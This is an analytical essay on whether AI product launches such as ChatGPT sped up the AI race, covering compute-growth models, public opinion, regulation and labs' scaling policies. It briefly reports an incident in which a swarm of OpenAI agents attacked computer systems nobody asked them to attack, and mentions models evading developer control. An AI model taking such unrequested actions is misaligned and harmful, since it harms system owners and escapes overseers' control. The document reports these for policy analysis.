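We can also use this model to check Christiano's guess of 1 to 2 weeks. A lasting 5 percent increase in research compute makes every milestone arrive sooner by the time it takes compute to grow 5 percent. OpenAI's compute has recently grown about four times a year, so a 5 percent increase saves 13 days and a 2 percent increase saves 5 days. On these assumptions, Christiano's guess is about right if the extra investment becomes extra research compute.

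The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will be able to automate coding completely. With one developer's settings, the date is 2030. When another developer ran the model with no growth in labs' compute after the start of 2027, the date moved to 2039. Stopping growth at the start of 2029 moved it only to March 2031, because labs would already have most of the compute they needed. In a related calculation, cutting a lab's compute by 90 percent made later progress about six times slower, with an 80 percent range from 3.5 to 8.

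These dates are uncertain. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. One of them, which controls whether growth in the time horizon speeds up, could by itself move the arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. That 21-year range is more than twice the nine-year delay from stopping compute growth in 2027.

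Compute growth may well slow down even if no one decides to slow it. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between starting a project and using the result. At that rate, a lab would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2035, rather than in 2030 as current growth would suggest. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post from 2025, expects training compute to grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029. Matching the increase from the roughly six years of scaling since ChatGPT would then take 20 to 25 years.

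These delays run to years, while Christiano and Habryka were arguing about weeks, because the effect of slower compute growth builds up every year, whereas a lasting 5 percent rise in investment happens only once. In the simple model above, if investment grows 49 percent a year instead of 65 percent, a level of capability that was five years away arrives almost seven months later. A release could therefore matter far more than either of them estimated if it made investment grow faster for several years.

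### The 2023 guesses and later events

Habryka's upper figure of $500 billion for AI investment in 2023 now looks much too high. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent about $155 billion on capital expenditure that year, and AI companies raised about $56 billion from investors. The total is about $211 billion, much of which had nothing to do with AI, though it leaves out salaries and government spending. Another participant in the 2023 discussion had already called Habryka's numbers inflated and guessed about $50 billion for the major companies.

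A smaller total makes ChatGPT's share larger. If the total was $100 billion, ChatGPT's $10 billion was 10 percent of it, and the simple model gives a speedup of 5 weeks for a lasting rise. But Habryka's weight of between 3 and 5 should then be lower, because the smaller total already leaves out much of the money that had little to do with frontier research, and using both in full would count the same correction twice.

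The $10 billion figure has held up better, and may even be low. In the quarter that ended in January 2024, Nvidia's customers spent almost $15 billion more on data-center products than a year earlier, or about $59 billion more at an annual rate. ChatGPT would have to account for only a sixth of that increase to reach $10 billion. But GPT-4 might have brought in the same customers a few months later, as Christiano expected.

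Habryka's assumption that new AI money would go mainly toward AGI is becoming more accurate, but this also lowers the weight each new dollar should get. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had 15 to 20 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start from 20 percent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, they will have about 40 percent after two and a half years and 80 percent after five. Most AI money would then already be going to frontier labs, so a dollar attracted by a new product could no longer count for three to five times as much as an average AI dollar.

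The two labs would then also have few other users left to take chips from. Epoch AI calculates that for the labs to keep quadrupling their compute, the whole industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. That would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

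## Should a lab answer for what others do after its release?

After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google set its own research budget and Meta ordered its own chips. If the release brought powerful AI some weeks closer, other people did most of the work, for their own reasons. Whether OpenAI should have considered this effect before the launch is partly a moral question about responsibility for other people's decisions. It also depends on the facts, because a release can lead to reactions that lower the risk, such as new laws.

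### Why a lab might have to count the effect

People who were building chatbots in 2022 could see that a release might start a race. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that Anthropic arguably had the chance to launch before ChatGPT but wasn't sure it wanted to "kick off a race". His account makes Anthropic look good, but in February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT came out, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* also listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the downsides that could lead the company to change its approach to releases.

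A safe product may also do far more harm through its effect on rivals than it does directly. In Gan's calibration, a year of safety research cuts the later hazard to 36 percent of what it would have been, so two weeks of research cut it by about 4 percent. If the chance of a catastrophe would otherwise be 10 percent, losing those two weeks would raise it to about 10.4 percent. For a catastrophe that killed a million people, that increase would mean roughly 4,000 more expected deaths, even if the product harmed none of its users. These numbers are only illustrative, and weeks lost while models are still weak may add much less risk.

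Hardly anyone outside the releasing lab can weigh this effect before a launch, because outsiders don't know what is coming or when. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) noted in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that ChatGPT's popularity surprised European Union lawmakers. Outside evaluators may soon know more, because Amodei (2026) promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to let a team of them work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. But their job would be to check safety practices, report incidents and help assess whether models are aligned, not to estimate what a launch will do to Google's budget.

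A lab is a biased judge of its own launches. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares while its chief executive proposed how to slow everyone down. This bias is a good reason for someone else to check the lab's reasoning, but the lab should still consider how its launches affect what others do.

### Other people's choices

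The most natural objection is that Google's managers could have ignored ChatGPT. They chose to hurry, so the consequences of hurrying are theirs.

A lab can have reason to consider what others will do after a release, even if it isn't to blame for their actions. If someone lends a car to a friend who often drives drunk and the friend crashes, the friend is to blame, but the lender still had a reason to refuse. The comparison is harsh on investors, who break no law by funding AI research and often believe they are doing good. It may therefore be wrong to blame OpenAI for what investors did, but OpenAI could still have asked, before launching, what they were likely to do.

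Labs already count other people's reactions when those reactions are good. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that other companies followed within months of Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them, so that those companies would copy those practices. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI likewise credits its own safety framework with helping to inspire commitments that 16 labs signed. If a lab takes credit when rivals copy its safety rules, it should also count what happens when they copy its products. Amodei largely accepts this, writing that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

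Another argument is that a rival would have launched something similar anyway. This can be true for each lab and still mislead the labs as a group. Suppose two labs each expect the other to launch a chatbot within a month. Each reasons that its own launch brings the product forward by at most a month, so both go ahead. If both had held back, the public might not have seen such a chatbot for a year.

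Conjecture, an AI safety company, similarly argued in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) that if every safety researcher dismissed their own contribution to faster progress, the contributions would add up. It also doubted that others would soon have found the same ideas, since few researchers worked at the cutting edge and they felt little market pressure before ChatGPT.

Conjecture's other argument, that a small early gain has large effects because progress is exponential, is weaker. If capability doubles every year, a one-time gain of 10 percent makes every later level of capability arrive about seven weeks sooner, whether the gain comes early or late. An early gain does more damage than a late one only if it also speeds up later growth, for example by attracting new competitors.

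### An effect nobody can measure

Christiano's and Habryka's estimates for ChatGPT ranged from 1 to 16 weeks, and nobody has settled which was more accurate. A lab might reasonably ask how to use such an estimate.

Labs routinely make large decisions based on uncertain forecasts. Anthropic's computing contracts, for example, depend on future sales. A rough estimate of a release's effect on rivals could at least help a lab decide how much to publicize it.

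The objection is more serious if we don't know whether a release raises or lowers the risk. The lab then has to choose a default. Conjecture wanted an overwhelming case before anyone advanced AI capabilities for the sake of safety, partly because people can gain money and prestige by finding arguments in favor. It also noted that one group can go ahead without anyone else's agreement.

The more labs that decide independently whether to launch a harmful product, the more likely it is that at least one will. Suppose that launching a product would do one unit of net harm, and that each lab's estimate of the harm is unbiased but typically off by about one unit. A single lab then has a 16 percent chance of wrongly concluding that the launch would do good. With ten labs, the chance that at least one makes this mistake and launches is 82 percent.

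Fortune (2025) reported the opposite worry about OpenAI. Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, argued that its 2025 statement on safety favored releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. A lab that followed this rule would always count its effect on rivals as zero, because it could never find such evidence for a danger that comes years later and from other companies' models.

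But a lab that follows Conjecture's standard and waits for overwhelming evidence may also do harm, if holding a product back can itself make the transition to powerful AI more dangerous.

### Counting the benefits too

A lab that counts the indirect harms of a successful product, such as bringing dangerous systems sooner, also has to count the indirect benefits, such as bringing new medicines sooner. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, writes that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers.

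About 60 million people die every year, or 2.3 million every two weeks. If powerful AI prevented a tenth of those deaths, having it two weeks sooner would save about 230,000 lives. That is far more than the 4,000 expected deaths in the earlier example, where the catastrophe killed a million people. But if the catastrophe killed everyone on Earth, raising its probability by 0.003 percentage points, less than a hundredth of the increase in the example, would cancel the gain. People who disagree about acceleration therefore often disagree about how bad the worst outcome could be, even if they agree about how many weeks sooner the AI would arrive.

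The lab should also count the product's usefulness, but only the part that users would not have found elsewhere. If a rival would have offered the same help with tax forms three months later, the lab can count only three months of that help. It can't claim the whole benefit while excluding harm on the grounds that it would have happened anyway.

More competition can also be a benefit. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. If one company with no competitors would be more dangerous than five companies in a race, a release that creates competitors may reduce the total danger. Someone who mainly fears a rushed race will think the same competitors add to the danger.

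### The argument from overhang

According to the overhang argument, steady releases can make the arrival of powerful AI safer even if they bring it sooner. Suppose the world already has enough chips for a training run 100 times larger than any so far, but nobody sees a reason to pay for it. A popular product then persuades a lab to train a model 10 times larger. The next lab can increase the size by at most another factor of 10, so society faces two smaller jumps instead of one large jump and can learn from the first before the second arrives.

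The same reasoning applies to what people know about AI. Christiano argued that without RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and that progress would have been slower at first but more abrupt once they noticed.

This view is the main basis for OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of gradually stronger models and learning from how people use them. In 2023 OpenAI argued that gradual change would give people and institutions time to understand AI, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. In 2025 it added that it had once imagined AGI as a sudden event, which would make it good practice to treat weak models with great caution. It had since come to see AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and thought developers could learn from each one how to make the next one safe.

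The argument works if the gap would have closed anyway and the release doesn't change the amount of unused computing power, but it fails if the release adds chips and competitors. In the example, if the popular product also leads companies to order ten times as many chips, the next lab can again train a model 100 times larger than any before it. The gap is then as wide as at the start, and the existing models are already ten times larger.

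ChatGPT fits both cases. Christiano expected that GPT-4 would have shown people how good language models were even without ChatGPT. If so, letting them try a weaker model first may have softened the surprise a little. But by the end of 2023, chipmakers were adding several times as much computing power each quarter as they had a year before. Even if GPT-4 and other products account for much of this increase, the boom clearly did more than use up idle chips.

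Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* (2024) accused OpenAI's chief executive of contradicting the argument. In February 2023, Altman had written that reaching AGI sooner would probably make the later stages more gradual, because fewer spare chips would be available. A year later, The Wall Street Journal reported that he was discussing raising up to $7 trillion to make more chips. Obsolete doubted that he would raise that much, but noted that even one percent of it would nearly double what the world had spent on chipmaking equipment the year before.

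Conjecture also questioned whether one can close a gap in knowledge without speeding up research. For a few years, mainly a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, knew that a language model does better when it reasons step by step. Once the trick became widely known, labs trained models to use it, and the models improved considerably. In Conjecture's view, the public's ignorance had been slowing progress. Conjecture is right about speed, but its argument doesn't address Christiano's worry that the same discovery might cause a bigger jump if labs made it later, with larger models.

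### Which weeks a release uses up

Whether earlier AI is worse also depends on which part of the schedule gets shorter. Amodei now wants labs to improve their models more slowly, but thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023. Models then could not deceive people well or act on their own, so studying them for alignment risks was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models can teach researchers a great deal, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

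Suppose models worth studying arrive after four years and dangerous ones after six, leaving two years for useful research. A release that makes everything happen four weeks earlier removes only four weeks of research on weak models and leaves those two years intact. But if the release makes all progress 10 percent faster, the two years shrink by more than nine weeks. ChatGPT may therefore have taken away little useful research time if it only brought the boom forward, but much more if it made progress permanently faster.

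OpenAI called ChatGPT's release a "Rorschach test" because people who expected AI to advance in a sudden jump saw it as harmful, while those who expected steady progress saw a chance to learn. But people can expect steady progress and still worry that competition will make labs take each step too quickly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, criticized OpenAI's statement more broadly in *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, calling it confusing about the expected pace of progress and arguing that OpenAI's plan for controlling superintelligence relied on unproven assumptions.

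A lab can sometimes learn from users without a public launch. OpenAI suggested that it might limit some future models to trusted users, or release tools that an AI had developed instead of the AI itself. Either approach would teach the lab less about ordinary use, but it would also excite investors and rivals less.

### Public concern after ChatGPT

Attention to AI can produce caution as well as money. In surveys by Pew Research Center (2026), 37 percent of US adults in November 2021 felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share was 38 percent in mid-December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT came out, and 52 percent by early August 2023. It has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since, although models have become far stronger.

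The timing suggests that the wave of attention after ChatGPT changed people's minds, but we can't attribute the change to one product, because GPT-4, Microsoft's misbehaving Bing chatbot and an open letter calling for a pause in training larger models all appeared in the same eight months. Pew's question also covers every kind of concern. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) describes young people who worry about losing jobs, and people with that worry don't necessarily demand slower frontier research.

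### Laws and institutes

The European Union's AI Act is the clearest case of a government responding to ChatGPT. Lawmakers were already negotiating the law when it appeared. In June 2023, the Parliament adopted a position that added rules for general-purpose AI and mentioned ChatGPT by name, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*. Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* credits European institutions with revising the law during negotiations and creating a separate set of rules for general-purpose models.

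How far this lowers the risk is much less certain. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks corporate influence in Brussels, reported in *Byte by byte* (2023) that ChatGPT spurred talk of regulating the models behind such products and that big technology companies lobbied against the regulation. Enforcement of the new rules was not due to begin until August 2026, and Tech Policy Press thought their effectiveness would depend on whether officials had the capacity and political will to use them.

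Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release. Britain's grew out of a task force that the government had given an initial £100 million in April. These dates also fit a response to the whole AI boom, including GPT-4 and the public warnings that followed it, better than a response to any single release.

Later government action is even harder to credit to ChatGPT. On September 29, 2026, almost four years after ChatGPT's release, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that it is voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. About two weeks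 before the signing, Amodei had published his call for a slowdown, citing AI's growing role in building new AI and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Such a failure gives people a much more direct reason for caution than a harmless chatbot does.

### Money and people for safety

OpenAI pledged computing power to a safety team in July 2023, just over seven months after it released ChatGPT. The timing is again consistent with the boom having led to the pledge, but OpenAI soon dissolved the team, so the pledge is poor evidence of a lasting gain. Amodei writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of its responsible practices. This suggests that a successful lab can attract people who care about safety, but it doesn't show that they all work on safety or that they would otherwise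 have worked on something else.

OpenAI wrote in 2023 that safety progress should increase relative to capability progress, which is a useful test. Suppose a release doubles world spending on safety from $100 million to $200 million and raises spending on capability from $10 billion to $15 billion. Capability gains 50 times as much new money as safety, but safety spending rises from 1 percent of capability spending to 1.3 percent. The release might reduce risk if safety learning depends on its share of resources, as Gan assumed, but it might increase risk if what matters is how many years researchers have before dangerous models arrive.

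| Effect of a release | Direction | Size | Certainty | What decides the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More money and competitors for frontier research | Usually raises risk | 1 to 16 weeks in the guesses about ChatGPT | Direction fairly likely, size very uncertain | Whether a race is more dangerous than one dominant lab |
| Change in overhang | Either | Unknown | Low | Whether the release adds chips and competitors or only uses up an existing gap |
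| Learning from public use | Lowers risk | Unknown | Moderate | Whether the lessons arrive in time to make stronger models safer |
| Public concern | Probably lowers risk | 14 percentage points from December 2022 to August 2023 | Timing clear, cause shared with other events | Whether people demand safer AI or only want their country to win |
| EU rules for general-purpose AI | Probably lowers risk | New legal regime | Link to ChatGPT strong, effect on risk unproven | Whether officials enforce the rules |
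| Safety institutes, funding and staff | Probably lowers risk | £100 million at first for Britain's task force | Link to any one release weak | Whether safety work grows faster than capability |

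## How labs' risk assessments treat the effect

OpenAI tried to forecast its own effect on the AI race before it launched GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 System Card*, a document about the model's risks and the company's precautions, briefly describes the attempt. OpenAI used "acceleration risk" to mean the risk that racing would lower safety standards, bad norms would spread, and powerful AI would arrive sooner. GPT-4 could contribute to all three even if it never gave a harmful answer.

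### The GPT-4 forecast

OpenAI recruited forecasters for their record in forecasting competitions, regardless of their knowledge of AI. It asked them how changing the date of GPT-4's launch, its publicity or the way the model was sold would affect concrete indicators of acceleration risk. The forecasters expected less acceleration if OpenAI waited another six months, and also if it publicized GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3.

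OpenAI launched without the extra six months and did not explain why. It did say it had learned from recent launches that keeping publicity low may achieve little when a product gives people easy access to new abilities. It did not name those launches, but ChatGPT, released with little fanfare while OpenAI was preparing GPT-4, fits the description.

We can't tell whether concern about speeding up the AI race delayed GPT-4. OpenAI wrote that acceleration risk was one reason it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before the launch. Another version of the same text gives eight months. The two figures may count from different dates, since OpenAI had been preparing the launch since early August, a little over seven months before, and said some safety work had begun earlier. But during those months OpenAI also had outside experts attack the model and trained it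 to refuse dangerous requests. If that work needed six months anyway, concern about acceleration didn't delay the launch.

OpenAI did not publish the questions, the indicators, the probabilities or the number of forecasters. Its summary would be true whether the delay cut acceleration by 1 percent or by half. Nobody outside the company can compare the forecast with what happened. For example, the forecasters might have predicted how long Google would take to release a comparable model. It took about eleven months, because Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra in December 2023 but did not release it until February 2024. If OpenAI had published a forecast of two years, readers would have seen that it was badly wrong and had reason to put less trust in the forecasters' view of the six-month delay.

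OpenAI also studied how GPT-4 might affect international stability. It concluded that the model's international effect would come mainly from increasing demand for competitors' products in other countries. It listed several conditions that could speed up AI development further, including government innovation policies, informal alliances between states, and know-how shared among scientists. The conclusion seems plausible, given the Chinese chatbots that followed ChatGPT. But OpenAI named no country and didn't estimate the extra demand, so the prediction is hard to disprove.

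OpenAI called its approach experimental and said it was working on more reliable estimates. Its system cards for GPT-4o in 2024 and GPT-5 in 2025 have no section on acceleration risk. They mostly cover what the models can do and how they misbehave.

### Harm that a model causes directly

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published six months after GPT-4's launch, covers only catastrophes that a model directly causes, so the chatbot in the example would pass. To count, a catastrophe must also be one that "wouldn't have occurred without" the model. The chatbot might meet that condition if its success left safety researchers too little time before a rival built a dangerous system.

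The idea for responsible scaling policies came from METR, then called ARC Evals, which had tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* describes a policy in which a developer states which dangerous abilities it can handle with its current protections. If tests show that a model's abilities exceed that limit, the developer stops building stronger models until its protections improve. These tests don't measure investors' enthusiasm, so that enthusiasm can't trigger a pause.

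METR had a different worry about rivals, that cautious developers might slow down while reckless ones rushed ahead, leaving the world no safer. It therefore suggested an exception that would let a developer continue if it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation, and told its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

Under its first policy, Anthropic judged how much danger a model added by comparing it with search engines and textbooks. It deliberately left other companies' language models out of the comparison to guard against a race in which each lab could excuse its own dangerous model by pointing to another lab's.

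### Rivals as a reason to go ahead

Anthropic has since given rivals' behavior more weight, as Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023, it would have loosened its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of its policy, from October 2024, allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections.

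The third version of Anthropic's policy, of February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. It also turned some of the company's most demanding safeguards, such as security against theft by governments, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped and others didn't, the least careful would set the pace. Axios' *The race to catch Claude* (2026) reported the change in the same week that it described Claude shaking financial markets and changing how people build startups. Anthropic was therefore loosening its policy because of its rivals' speed while its own success gave them a reason to hurry.

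Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on July 8, 2026, allows the company to justify going ahead partly by its marginal risk, which is the risk its own systems add given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If Anthropic relies on this argument when the industry's overall risk is high, it has to publish extra information, including a comparison of its models and safeguards with competitors', the benefits of continuing, and its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, Anthropic also needs approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the board's members.

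The result depends heavily on the word "unavoidably." Suppose rivals' systems pose an 8 percent chance of catastrophe if Anthropic holds back a product, and a 10 percent chance if it launches, because the product's success brings those rivals more money. Anthropic's own model adds another 0.5 percentage points. If Anthropic treats the full 10 percent as unavoidable, it will report a marginal risk of 0.5 points, although its launch adds 2.5. The comparison with competitors would not reveal the missing 2 points, because it describes how capable and careful rivals are but does not estimate how they would have behaved without the launch.

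This mistake could grow with each successful product. The product would help rivals build stronger systems, which would make the next Anthropic model look less dangerous by comparison. The 2023 policy prevented this by leaving rivals' models out of the calculation.

Anthropic assumes that it can influence how careful its rivals are. It hopes they will copy its safety practices, and it has made several promises that depend on what safety practices they adopt. For example, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is much better and Anthropic could adopt it at a similar cost. Anthropic intends these promises to help avoid an accidental race to the bottom. But the policy does not require Anthropic to estimate its influence on how fast rivals work.

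The omission could weaken Anthropic's strictest promise. Anthropic says it will delay development if it develops a highly capable model, roughly one that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but the promise ends if Anthropic no longer thinks it has a significant lead. A launch that helps rivals catch up would therefore shorten the time the promise applies.

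Williams and Freund at first disliked the February rewrite, mainly because Anthropic had dropped the promise to pause, but warmed to it after a closer look. They thought the old exception would have tempted Anthropic to understate how much risk it was adding, and they preferred a company that openly admits what it will not do. They still worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. OpenAI had included this kind of spread of bad norms in acceleration risk.

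### Anthropic's own account of acceleration

Anthropic has acknowledged the effect more clearly in its reporting than in its policy. In the "Acceleration dynamics" section of its first full Risk Report, from February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it may speed up other developers even if it keeps the direct risks of its own models low. Those developers might train on its models' outputs (distillation) or get ideas from leaks and from studying its models. Anthropic may also attract investment to the field by showing that AI can make money, and its large orders for computing power may lead suppliers to build more. The developers who benefit may have weaker safeguards than Anthropic.

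Anthropic said it was not obvious whether faster AI development raises or lowers risk overall. Faster development would leave researchers less time to study models that are informative but not yet dangerous, and society less time to adapt and regulate. But it might also mean that powerful AI arrives while democracies still lead and developers still use training methods that are relatively unlikely to produce dangerous goals, and before chips are extremely plentiful.

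The argument about democracies is a weak defense of product launches. A launch helps preserve the lead only if it speeds up labs in democracies more than labs elsewhere. If everyone works 10 percent faster, a 12-month lead shrinks to about 11 months. A successful American product can also encourage Chinese investors, and Chinese labs can learn from it or distill it.

Anthropic called these effects "meaningful caveats" to its conclusion that the risks were low, but did not estimate their size. It hoped to make further progress on distillation in particular. Anthropic has a commercial reason to stop distillation, which also threatens its business, but not to reduce investors' enthusiasm, because its fundraising depends on it.

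The report also has about four pages on the benefits of Anthropic's position as a leading lab and about one on acceleration. The benefits it lists include discounts of 70 to 75 percent for nonprofits, advice to policymakers, and safety methods that other developers have adopted. Anthropic concluded that the benefits of its work so far outweighed the harms to society. That conclusion is hard to assess without an estimate of acceleration. If the direct risks are low, as Anthropic believed, speeding up other developers could be the largest harm.

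Later in 2026, Anthropic took a clearer position on whether speed is dangerous. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes the company as saying that effectively slowing AI development, if this were possible, "would likely be a good thing". Anthropic wanted more time to deal with the technology's implications. A company that holds this view should also think that speeding up the whole field is probably bad.

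In an outside review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported the February report's conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model, which METR considered too small and too coarse to show much about the overall risk. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate it fully. Anthropic had a defined threshold and internal data for assessing automated research, but it had neither for assessing its effect on investors and rivals.

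In its August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also saw signs that its models were getting better at automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) liked that the company covered both the absolute risk and the risk it adds given that other developers exist.

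At the end of that month, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* distinguished two kinds of pacing. Within a company, pacing means choosing safety over speed when they conflict. Across the field, it means setting up processes that prevent a race to the bottom. A product launch doesn't fit neatly into either category, because one company makes the decision but the whole field may speed up as a result.

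### Faster because of AI or because of money

Anthropic tracks faster research as a danger in itself, but only when AI causes the speedup. In October 2024, it added a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had two such thresholds. The higher one was the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", where effective scaling means the combined growth in computing power and the efficiency of algorithms. A model that reached it would have needed, at a minimum, security against theft by governments.

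Under version 3.4, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. It also crosses the threshold if progress doubles, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the increase and further acceleration likely. Anthropic excludes increases that come from more staff, more compute or higher general productivity.

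Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a lab that normally triples both its compute and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, so its effective compute grows 9-fold. At double the rate, the lab would make two years' progress in one, and its effective compute would grow 81-fold.

Suppose revenue from a hugely successful chatbot pays for 27 times as much compute in a year, while algorithms still become three times as efficient. Effective compute again grows 81-fold, but the lab does not cross the threshold because the extra progress comes from compute. The lab would probably cross it if AI researchers produced the same increase by making algorithms 27 times as efficient. Safety researchers would have equally little time in both cases.

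The distinction makes sense because Anthropic wants to detect the start of recursive self-improvement, in which better AI builds better AI faster and faster. Growth that depends on money can stop when investors lose confidence or chip factories can't keep up. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that a model does not cross the threshold if it merely makes up for a slowdown from other causes. It admitted that the threshold had been difficult to define in practice.

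Davidson (2025) proposed stricter rules in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, which he describes as a rough research note. The danger threshold is AI that makes a lab's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–2023. At that pace, a lab that used to halve the compute needed for a given result every year would cut it to an eighth. Because the jump from normal to triple speed might come suddenly, Davidson wants labs to pause earlier, when AI has doubled the pace or can do many research tasks on its own, unless they have strong protections in place. These would include outside approval of major decisions and security that keeps governments from stealing the model.

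Davidson is also mainly concerned with progress that AI causes, but the proposal partly covers other causes. Under it, a lab that makes three years' worth of software progress in 18 months should pause at least temporarily while it finds out why. Davidson thinks many of the same protections may be necessary even if AI isn't the reason, but does not pursue the point.

Another proposal is a speed limit, which would apply whatever the cause. A lab would work out how fast it can improve its models while its safety procedures still work, and promise not to go faster. At high speed, evaluators might not repeat their tests often enough, and employees might not have time to report violations. A public limit could also reassure rivals that they needn't rush. But the lab could exceed its limit to avoid falling behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. Davidson considered speed limits less urgent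 than security and outside oversight.

A speed limit would keep a lab from using all its new income to speed up its own research, but it would not cover how the lab's products affect other companies. A lab could obey its limit and still launch a chatbot that leads three rivals to double their budgets.

### Other frameworks and laws

Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with frameworks similar to Anthropic's. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. The European Union's Code of Practice helps companies comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and California's SB 53 is a state law on frontier AI. The 2025 versions of all four leave out the investment that follows a successful launch, or at least don't name it:

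| Document | Faster research by AI | Investment that follows a launch | Rivals' behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Highest threshold includes a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Not covered | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Threshold for AI that has substantially sped up AI progress | Not covered | Google DeepMind's adoption of its measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
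| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Ability to automate AI research counts as a possible source of risk | Not named, though companies must look for further risks | No estimate of how a launch affects rivals' spending |
| California SB 53, September 2025 | No separate threshold | Outside the definition of catastrophic risk in nearly all cases | No estimate required |

OpenAI's criteria make it hard to add acceleration risk to its framework, which tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. OpenAI called its own estimates of acceleration experimental in 2023, so the effect would probably fail the measurability test. OpenAI also promises to check that any adjustment to its safeguards does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. This check is useful against following reckless rivals, but it applies to weaker safeguards, not to popular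 products.

The EU's rules leave companies the most room to count the effect as a risk. Companies that sign the code of practice must assess the risks of mass-casualty weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and must look for other systemic risks, which could include acceleration. But the AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A lawyer could argue that ChatGPT's effect on investment falls outside that definition, because ChatGPT drew investment by being popular, and developers could already use similarly capable models.

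California's definition requires the harm to arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of several listed things, such as helping to create a biological weapon or evading its developer's control, so several years of additional investment would not qualify. The definition otherwise seems broader than Anthropic's original one, because it covers a foreseeable risk that a developer's work on a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. Even a broader legal definition would not automatically change Anthropic's policy, because Anthropic deals with the definitions in such laws in separate documents.

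### What an assessment would need

A lab that wanted to repeat the GPT-4 exercise properly would first have to choose what to measure. Spending alone would miss much of what OpenAI meant by acceleration risk:

| Indicator | What it could reveal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals' capital expenditure plans | More money for chips | They include warehouses and ordinary cloud services |
| Rivals' research compute | More frontier research | Labs rarely publish how they divide their compute |
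| Rivals' release dates, compared with earlier plans | Pressure to hurry | The earlier plans are secret |
| Weeks of safety testing before each release | Lower safety standards | Labs do not measure this in the same way |
| Changes to rivals' safety frameworks | The spread of good or bad norms | Companies rarely admit that a competitor was the reason |

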